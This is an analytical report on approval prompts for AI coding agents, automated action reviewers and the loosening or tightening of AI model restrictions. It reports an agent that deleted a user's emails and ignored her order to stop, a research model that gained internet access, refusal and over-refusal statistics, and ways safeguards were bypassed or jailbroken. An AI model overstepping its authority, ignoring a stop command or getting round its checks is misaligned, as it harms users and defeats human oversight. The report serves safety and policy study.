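A company AI account also does little for people who hide their AI use from their employer. In the Melbourne survey, 61% of AI users had at some point avoided revealing that they had used AI in their work. A company account may let the employer see who uses AI and for what, which helps the security department but gives some employees a reason to keep using AI on their phones. Kirlappos and colleagues found that many rule-breakers add protections of their own, which they call shadow security. A firm that promises not to punish past use might therefore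 learn which public tools its staff prefer and what they already deliberately leave out of their prompts.

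## Approval prompts on AI coding agents

An AI coding agent uses a language model to edit a developer's files and run commands on their computer. Many agents ask for approval before they act, which makes the approval prompt a default-deny control. Developers approve nearly every request, often without reading it closely, and many have set their agents to ask less often or not at all. Microsoft had the same problem earlier with the approval prompts in Windows Vista.

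### User Account Control in Windows Vista

Most home computers had a single account with full administrative rights, so any program the owner opened could change the whole system. Vista's User Account Control (UAC) paused such a program until the owner responded to a prompt to approve the change.

According to Microsoft figures that Fathi gave in *User Account Control* in October 2008, home users approved 89% of the prompts in Vista and 91% after its first major update. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific reasons why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi, who ran development of the core of Windows, worried that people were answering out of habit. The habit of approving requests without reading them, formed after many harmless ones, is called approval fatigue.

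Windows Vista's prompts did some good even when nobody read them, because they annoyed customers and so gave software companies a reason to write programs that did not need administrative rights. The number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 in Vista's first months to 168,149 in August 2008.

Windows 7 then loosened the default. It still prompted when a program tried to change the computer, but no longer when the owner changed Windows settings, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*. Microsoft had tried both defaults on users of an early version. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* reports that people found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. About 1 session in 7 passed that limit under Vista's rule, compared with 1 in 24 under the looser one. The two groups had similar rates of malware infection, but DeVaan did not give their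 sizes, and a small trial could easily miss a difference in something so rare.

Under the looser default, UAC's own level counted as a Windows setting, so a program already on the machine could lower it without a prompt. Microsoft first defended this, but after more criticism it announced in *Windows 7 Latest News on UAC Changes* that changing the level would require confirmation. Windows 11 now has a stricter option, Administrator Protection, which requires users to approve every administrative action. Brink notes in *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11* that it is off by default.

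### How Claude Code asked for approval

Claude Code is the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, its normal default was to ask before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Suppose a developer asks it to fix a faulty date calculation:

1. The agent reads the relevant files, which needs no approval.
2. It proposes a change to one file, and the developer approves.
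3. It asks to run the tests, and the developer approves.
4. A test fails, so the agent asks to edit the file again and then to repeat the tests.

That one small repair produced four prompts, all for harmless actions. A developer can reduce the number with an allow-rule, a standing exception for a kind of command. Another setting, whose name begins with "dangerously", skips nearly all the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns against using it except in an isolated environment where the agent cannot reach anything valuable.

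Users who read an approval prompt may still not know what they are allowing. Most prompts show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs. A command that starts a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows everything inside the script.

Suppose a developer gets 200 prompts a day, and that reading one properly takes 15 seconds while clicking through takes 2. Careful reading adds 43 minutes a day. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the developer sees one about every 50 working days and spends 36 extra hours to catch it. That time is well spent if the command would have wiped a customer database, but not if it would have deleted a scratch file.

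### What the approval rates show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, noting that users approve only 61% of the plans Claude presents before starting work.

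A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because someone who read every request carefully would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all of them were safe. OpenAI trusts an automated reviewer to catch dangerous actions by its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

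| Request | Who decided | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| System change in Windows Vista, 2008 | Home users | 89–91% |
| Claude Code action, March 2026 | Users | 93% |
| Claude Code action, August 2026 | Users | 97% |
| Claude Code plan, August 2026 | Users | 61% |
| Codex action outside its permitted area, 2026 | Automated reviewer | 99% |

The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. It suggests that people read plans, but a developer may reject a plan because another approach would be better, which is seldom a reason to reject a request to run the tests.

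The settings files are better evidence of circumvention. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general programming tool such as Python, which is almost as broad. Nearly all rule-writers gave such broad permission if those percentages are shares of all active users, or about half if they are shares of rule-writers only. Trębacz and colleagues found the same Python rule among a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff. One configuration file gave the agent standing permission to start another copy of itself with the checks off.

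A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began with approval prompts bypassed. Some presumably ran in isolated environments, where Anthropic considers bypassing acceptable, so fewer than a quarter count as circumvention.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

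The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

The check let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding a tired human to the check would have helped very little.

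Anthropic published these results to support a change it wanted to make to its product, and the testers had little reason to care what happened because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code or data at risk. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably check more carefully, but developers see these prompts for months, which gives them far longer to form the habit. The fall from 17% to 5% may also exaggerate the effect of fatigue, because people who click fast reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been less careful from the start.

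Human reviewers did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaches.

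Yan's participants judged only 18 requests, each described in plain language, and more than a third were worth refusing. Anthropic's testers saw dozens of technical requests, only one of which was bad. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that how well people review requests depends greatly on how many they see and how often a refusal is justified.

Writing rules in advance did not help Yan's participants. Those who wrote their own set 81% of them to "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of excessive actions.

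### What developers report

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that an agent defeats its purpose if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

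About three-quarters of them checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. This is a sensible use of limited attention, provided that dangerous requests look dangerous.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets or other sensitive files, at 21%. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were nearly as likely as the rest to often approve some actions without close review (61% compared with 67%), and the difference could be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards does not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

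Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and see more prompts. Awareness training alone therefore looks unlikely to solve the problem.

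Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample is representative. Wu and colleagues also discarded nearly two-thirds of their 583 submissions, many because the respondent had finished suspiciously fast.

### When an agent acts without approval

Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. She had not waived approval, but nothing in the software enforced her instruction. An enforced prompt would have blocked the first deletion until she answered.

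*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed choice. These counts don't measure how risky it is to skip approval, because they leave out the sessions in which users skipped it and nothing went wrong.

To compare harm under manual approval and under its automated check, Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

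These are shares of flagged sessions, so a lower share does not necessarily mean a safer mode. Suppose there were 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 automated ones, and 6 in each group did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%, although both modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

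### Asking only at the boundary

Other companies still have a person decide by default but ask less often. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which folders it can change and its network access. By default, it edits files and runs routine commands there without asking, and prompts the user when it needs to go beyond those limits. Users can instead send those requests to the automated reviewer, which OpenAI says changes who answers them but doesn't enlarge the sandbox.

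Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The sandbox thus accounted for most of the reduction in prompts, without anyone having to judge whether an action was safe. But 720 interruptions were still too many for some people. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustrated users switch to full access, which removes the sandbox as well. OpenAI prevents this among its own staff with the settings in *Running Codex safely*, which turn on the automated reviewer and make the sandbox compulsory.

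Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes the same three choices for that data company's agent: default approvals, an automatic mode still in preview, and a bypass.

### What the automated check does

Anthropic introduced its check in March 2026 as an optional setting called auto mode. A second AI model reviews the user's request and the agent's next action, and blocks actions that seem destructive, hard to reverse or outside what the user authorised. File reads and ordinary edits inside the project skip this review. A separate scan looks for hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files.

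When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In Anthropic's March tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. That is close to the 0.5% rate of false denials in the office example at the start of this report, but here the agent deals with most of them. A wrong block can be annoying, but it usually leads to another attempt by the agent instead of taking 20 minutes of somebody's day, so users have much less reason to turn the check off.

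The check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the missed cases, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Anthropic has since strengthened the check but still warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

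### Whether the new default loosened the control

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans. By 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions still start in manual mode when they are run by automated scripts or when the organisation uses Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

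The new default loosened the control for developers who read every prompt. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for them, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The prompts had already stopped working as a control for developers who approved everything, so the new default replaced a control that was no longer effective. Auto mode is stricter than before for people with very broad allow-rules, because it ignores those rules and sends the commands to the check.

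Whether manual review catches more than the check depends heavily on how many users are careful. Suppose careful reviewers catch 95% of dangerous commands, everyone else catches 13.6%, as the testers did, and the check catches 83%. Manual review does better overall only if at least 85% of users are careful. If the others catch half instead, at least 73% of users must still be careful. Fewer than half of the practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues even claimed to read requests carefully. The change was therefore probably an improvement on average, even if Anthropic's experiment considerably understated how well people review commands.

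Auto mode also encourages people to leave an agent working for hours, which may give it more chances to do damage. At those rates, the agent would have to attempt about five times as many dangerous actions for as many to get through as under the testers' review. Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which is far less than five times as much work.

Developers who had already set their sessions to start with prompts bypassed need the new default most, but they keep their old setting. Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch.

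## Restrictions on AI models and the pressure to loosen them

AI companies restrict their models mainly by training them to refuse some requests, running filters that can block a request or an answer, and writing terms of use that forbid certain uses. Since 2025 they have loosened some of these restrictions and tightened others. Experience with older controls suggests where the pressure to loosen AI restrictions would come from, but it predicts only part of what has happened.

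### Which restrictions are default-deny

Most restrictions on AI models list forbidden things and allow everything else. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes a filter that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and nothing else. Somebody who wants a recipe or a contract summary should never notice it, whereas SELinux can block a program's action just because no rule allows it. Most refusals and terms of use therefore only loosely resemble default-deny controls.

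Some newer AI restrictions are closer to default-deny. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filter blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters with a "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Other restrictions deny access by default to anyone who has not been approved. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, but an organisation has to apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a similar scheme, Daybreak, with two levels of access for approved security staff.

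| Restriction | Example | What happens to a case that no rule mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | A model declines to help with a weapon | Usually allowed |
| Narrow filter | Sonnet 4.5's weapons filter | Allowed |
| Broad filter | Fable 5's biology filter at launch | Blocked, within biology |
| Approved access | Mythos, Daybreak | Blocked until the company approves the user |
| Terms of use | A ban on mass surveillance | Usually allowed |

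### Four predictions

The research on people and the cases of older controls suggest four predictions about restrictions on AI models:

1. Pressure to loosen follows false refusals more than correct ones. A false refusal is a model's or filter's rejection of a harmless request, the AI form of a false denial. In hospitals, nurses overrode the barcode check mostly because a barcode was missing or would not scan.
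2. Vendors and large customers loosen restrictions more than individual users do, much as one software manual can turn off SELinux for all of a vendor's customers.
3. Temporary exceptions last, like the broad firewall rules that nobody went back to narrow.
4. A visible disaster reverses the direction for a time. Samsung banned chatbots after its leaks in 2023 and adopted three of them in 2026.

The fourth has the least evidence behind it, since few of the older cases involved a disaster that everyone could see.

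### Where false refusals occur

False refusals are rare on ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 explicitly declined about 2 of 3,600 questions (0.06%), and the older GPT-4o declined about 16 (0.44%). Fourteen of GPT-4o's refusals were in Swahili or Zulu, so speakers of those languages were refused more often than the average suggests.

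False refusals are much more common when a request is close to a subject that developers consider dangerous. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gives results for OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models tend to mistake for harmful ones. A filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter caused about three-quarters of the false refusals, so retraining the model without changing the filter could have removed only the other quarter.

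In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of benign biology research requests. That figure comes from only 12 prompts, each run five times, so it is a poor estimate of how often biologists encounter refusals. DeepSeek R1 refused none of the 180 requests in the same baseline test, which is not clearly better, because some were borderline requests that a careful developer might want a model to refuse. Framing also mattered a great deal, with Amazon Nova Pro refusing 0.6% of requests in the baseline and 86.7% in one of four alternative framings.

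Refusals are hard to count accurately. Some researchers use software that searches for typical refusal phrases. On the full set of prompts in the *Door-in-the-Face* study, this method gave refusal rates of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Opus 5. Judging the answers by their content gave rates of 20.9% and 11.5%. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase but then answers, while Opus 5 declines in more conversational language that the software doesn't detect.

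### How Anthropic cut them

Users have complained about false refusals, which fits the first prediction. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes developers and researchers frustrated that a new filter blocked harmless requests. A model's developer can respond to such complaints by weakening the filter or making it more accurate.

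Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests have become more accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the first version added refusals in about 19 of 5,000 randomly chosen conversations (0.38%). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version flagged 0.05% of live traffic. In the new design, a first check that uses little compute screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate second check. Only the second check can refuse, so the first can be oversensitive without itself blocking harmless requests.

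Both rates include correct blocks. Suppose 50 conversations in a million really seek help with a weapon and both versions catch all 50. The first version would block about 3,800 conversations and the second about 500, so false refusals would fall from about 3,750 to 450. Nine in ten of the second version's blocks would still be mistakes, but far fewer people would have a reason to complain.

The lower rate does not seem to have come from weakening the filter. People paid to defeat the new version spent more than 1,700 hours trying, and none found a single method that produced fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. Cunningham and colleagues all work at Anthropic, which has an interest in the result.

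For Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic also moved the line between what is blocked and what is allowed. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company knew the original filter would block many harmless questions, and accepted this so that it could release the model for other work. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests.

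This is the best case for the view that some loosening corrects excess caution, because it helps patients who have questions about a blood test while giving attackers little. Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional drug research. Outsiders can't judge the trade-off because the announcement gives no figure for how many dangerous requests get past the new filter.

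Anthropic also made each false refusal less disruptive. When the filter blocks a question, a less capable model answers it instead, so the user gets something useful and has less reason to look for a way around the filter.

Some complaints were more about secrecy than false refusals. Fable 5 limited its help with developing advanced AI models and originally did not tell users it was doing so. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reports that after criticism the company apologised and made the limits visible but did not remove them. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. People were angry partly because Anthropic had hidden the restriction, and more accurate filters would not have fixed that.

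### OpenAI's changes to its model rules

OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behavior in the Model Spec. In 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a major revision that stressed people's freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions" while keeping guardrails against real harm.

Competition was part of OpenAI's reasoning. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* quotes OpenAI's view that companies building products on its models would be "less competitive in an open market" if they had "overly restrictive rules". The same argument applies to OpenAI, whose customers can move to a rival. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also gives a reason unrelated to profit, that more people should be able to use AI, understand it and help shape it.

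OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) says that a later revision, in August 2026, clarified what kinds of relationship a model may simulate with teenagers, how it should handle false premises, and how it should describe its own limits. None of these changes obviously loosened the rules. The 2025 revision supports the second prediction, since one company changed the rules for all its users at once. But the published rules do not show how much the models' behaviour changed, because a company can relax its written rules and keep a strict filter.

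### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The US Defense Department, an Anthropic customer, pushed hardest for looser terms in 2026. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had signed a contract worth up to $200 million the previous summer, and Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model on its classified networks.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy memo calling for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). It gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to contracts for AI services.

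Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) lists two exceptions the company wanted to keep: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that current models are too unreliable for such weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems and label the company a "supply chain risk".

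The department replied that it did not need a supplier to set these limits. It said that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that its own policy restricts autonomous weapons (The Next Web, 2026). An official told Semafor, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception" (*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*).

Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, had a more practical worry, that the department could lose access to Claude. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president in January, Anthropic asked the defence contractor Palantir whether the operation had used the model. Anthropic called this a routine question. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports that Michael took the question as a sign that access could be lost, and imagined a guardrail or refusal putting troops at risk in the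 next fight.

A refusal in the middle of an operation could get people killed, so Michael had good reason to want more than one supplier. That risk is a weaker reason to remove the two exceptions, because Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, they had not affected any mission. The argument that the law already forbids these uses also helps both sides less than it seems. If the law does forbid them, the department gives up little by putting the limits in a contract, and Anthropic gains little unless the rules change. But the limits on autonomous weapons are partly the department's own policy, which it can rewrite without asking Congress, so the real disagreement was over who gets to set them.

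This dispute does not fit the first prediction well, because the pressure came from officials' fear of a refusal rather than an actual one. It resembles the instructions in software manuals to disable SELinux before it has blocked anything.

It fits the second prediction much better. By mid-February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their guardrails for unclassified military work, though these still applied to ordinary users, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI agreed to classified use for "all lawful purposes". By May, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed eight companies that had accepted "lawful operational use", including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

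OpenAI disputes that it gave up protection. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company keeps control of its filters, supplies its models only through the cloud, and has cleared staff involved. The company lists mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons among the uses it forbids, and in March it added explicit wording against domestic surveillance. But the weapons clause applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the rules in force at signing; otherwise, a change in policy could widen what the contract allows.

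Anthropic lost the Department of War as a customer after keeping its exceptions. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) confirmed that the company had received the supply-chain designation on 4 March and would challenge it in court. He also offered to keep supplying the military during a changeover.

The courts have since split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s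 Case Next?*

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. A vendor that accepts such a loss to keep two restrictions is a clear exception to the second prediction, though the other companies' agreements suggest it is unusual.

### Users who want no restrictions

Individual users cannot renegotiate a contract, but they can switch to another model. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Developers cannot add a filter to a copy that somebody has already downloaded, and other people publish altered copies with the refusals removed.

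There is clearly some demand for these copies, but its size is hard to establish because nobody can observe what people run on private machines. Download counts can overstate use, since an enthusiast may download ten versions to compare them, or understate it, since a single copy on a server may serve thousands of people. Many users may also see no need for an altered copy. The original open-weight DeepSeek R1, for example, refused none of the biology requests in *RefusalBench*'s baseline.

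The second prediction is therefore only partly testable. A user who installs an altered model removes restrictions for one person or a small group. One change to a supplier's terms could affect far more people, since the Defense Department's AI platform had more than 1.3 million users by May 2026. But those users mostly want help with office work and may never ask for anything the old terms forbade. Someone who seeks out a model that never refuses is different, because they may already have a particular request in mind.

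### Whether temporary exceptions last

There is little evidence yet on the third prediction. The clearest temporary exception came from the government. In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out, and the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran. The six months were due to end in late August, but the San Francisco judge blocked the government-wide ban that same month, so the case cannot show whether the department would have met its deadline.

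The exceptions for approved users have grown. Anthropic gave a small number of cybersecurity partners access to Mythos 5 in June, and by November it had expanded programmes through which security and life-science organisations could apply. Anthropic never described the exceptions as temporary, so their growth does not confirm the prediction. They are also narrower than removing the filter for everybody, and may reduce the pressure to do so.

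Anthropic did loosen one temporary restriction roughly as promised. It had presented Fable 5's near-total block on biology as a way to release the model while it improved the filter, and it narrowed the block within two months.

### Tightening in 2026

The prediction about disasters is partly right, but alarms short of a disaster were enough to tighten restrictions. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reported a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

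Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Within five months, the US government had punished Anthropic for keeping two restrictions and pushed it to add another.

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited internet access that September. Afterwards, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and it now runs frontier training without live internet access. Because this restriction applies to OpenAI's researchers rather than its customers, people outside the company have little reason to press for its removal.

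Anthropic then tightened its restrictions, although no disaster had occurred. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It had also delayed training its next model, and he said no incident had prompted the delay.

Much of the tightening is better explained by the models becoming more capable. A web server is about as dangerous this year as last, so the case for confining it stays the same while the false denials accumulate, whereas a new AI model may be able to do harm that the previous one could not. For this reason, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model. It did so again with Fable 5.1 because of that model's greater hacking ability, although improved filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The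 filters were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

The same company can therefore tighten some restrictions and loosen others within weeks. Anthropic made Fable 5 stricter about code at the end of June and more relaxed about biology in early August. The export controls on the two models lasted 18 days and OpenAI's pause lasted 11, but both led to restrictions that remained after they ended. OpenAI's ban on live internet access was about two months old in early December, so it was too early to tell whether the ban would remain once a project needed the internet.
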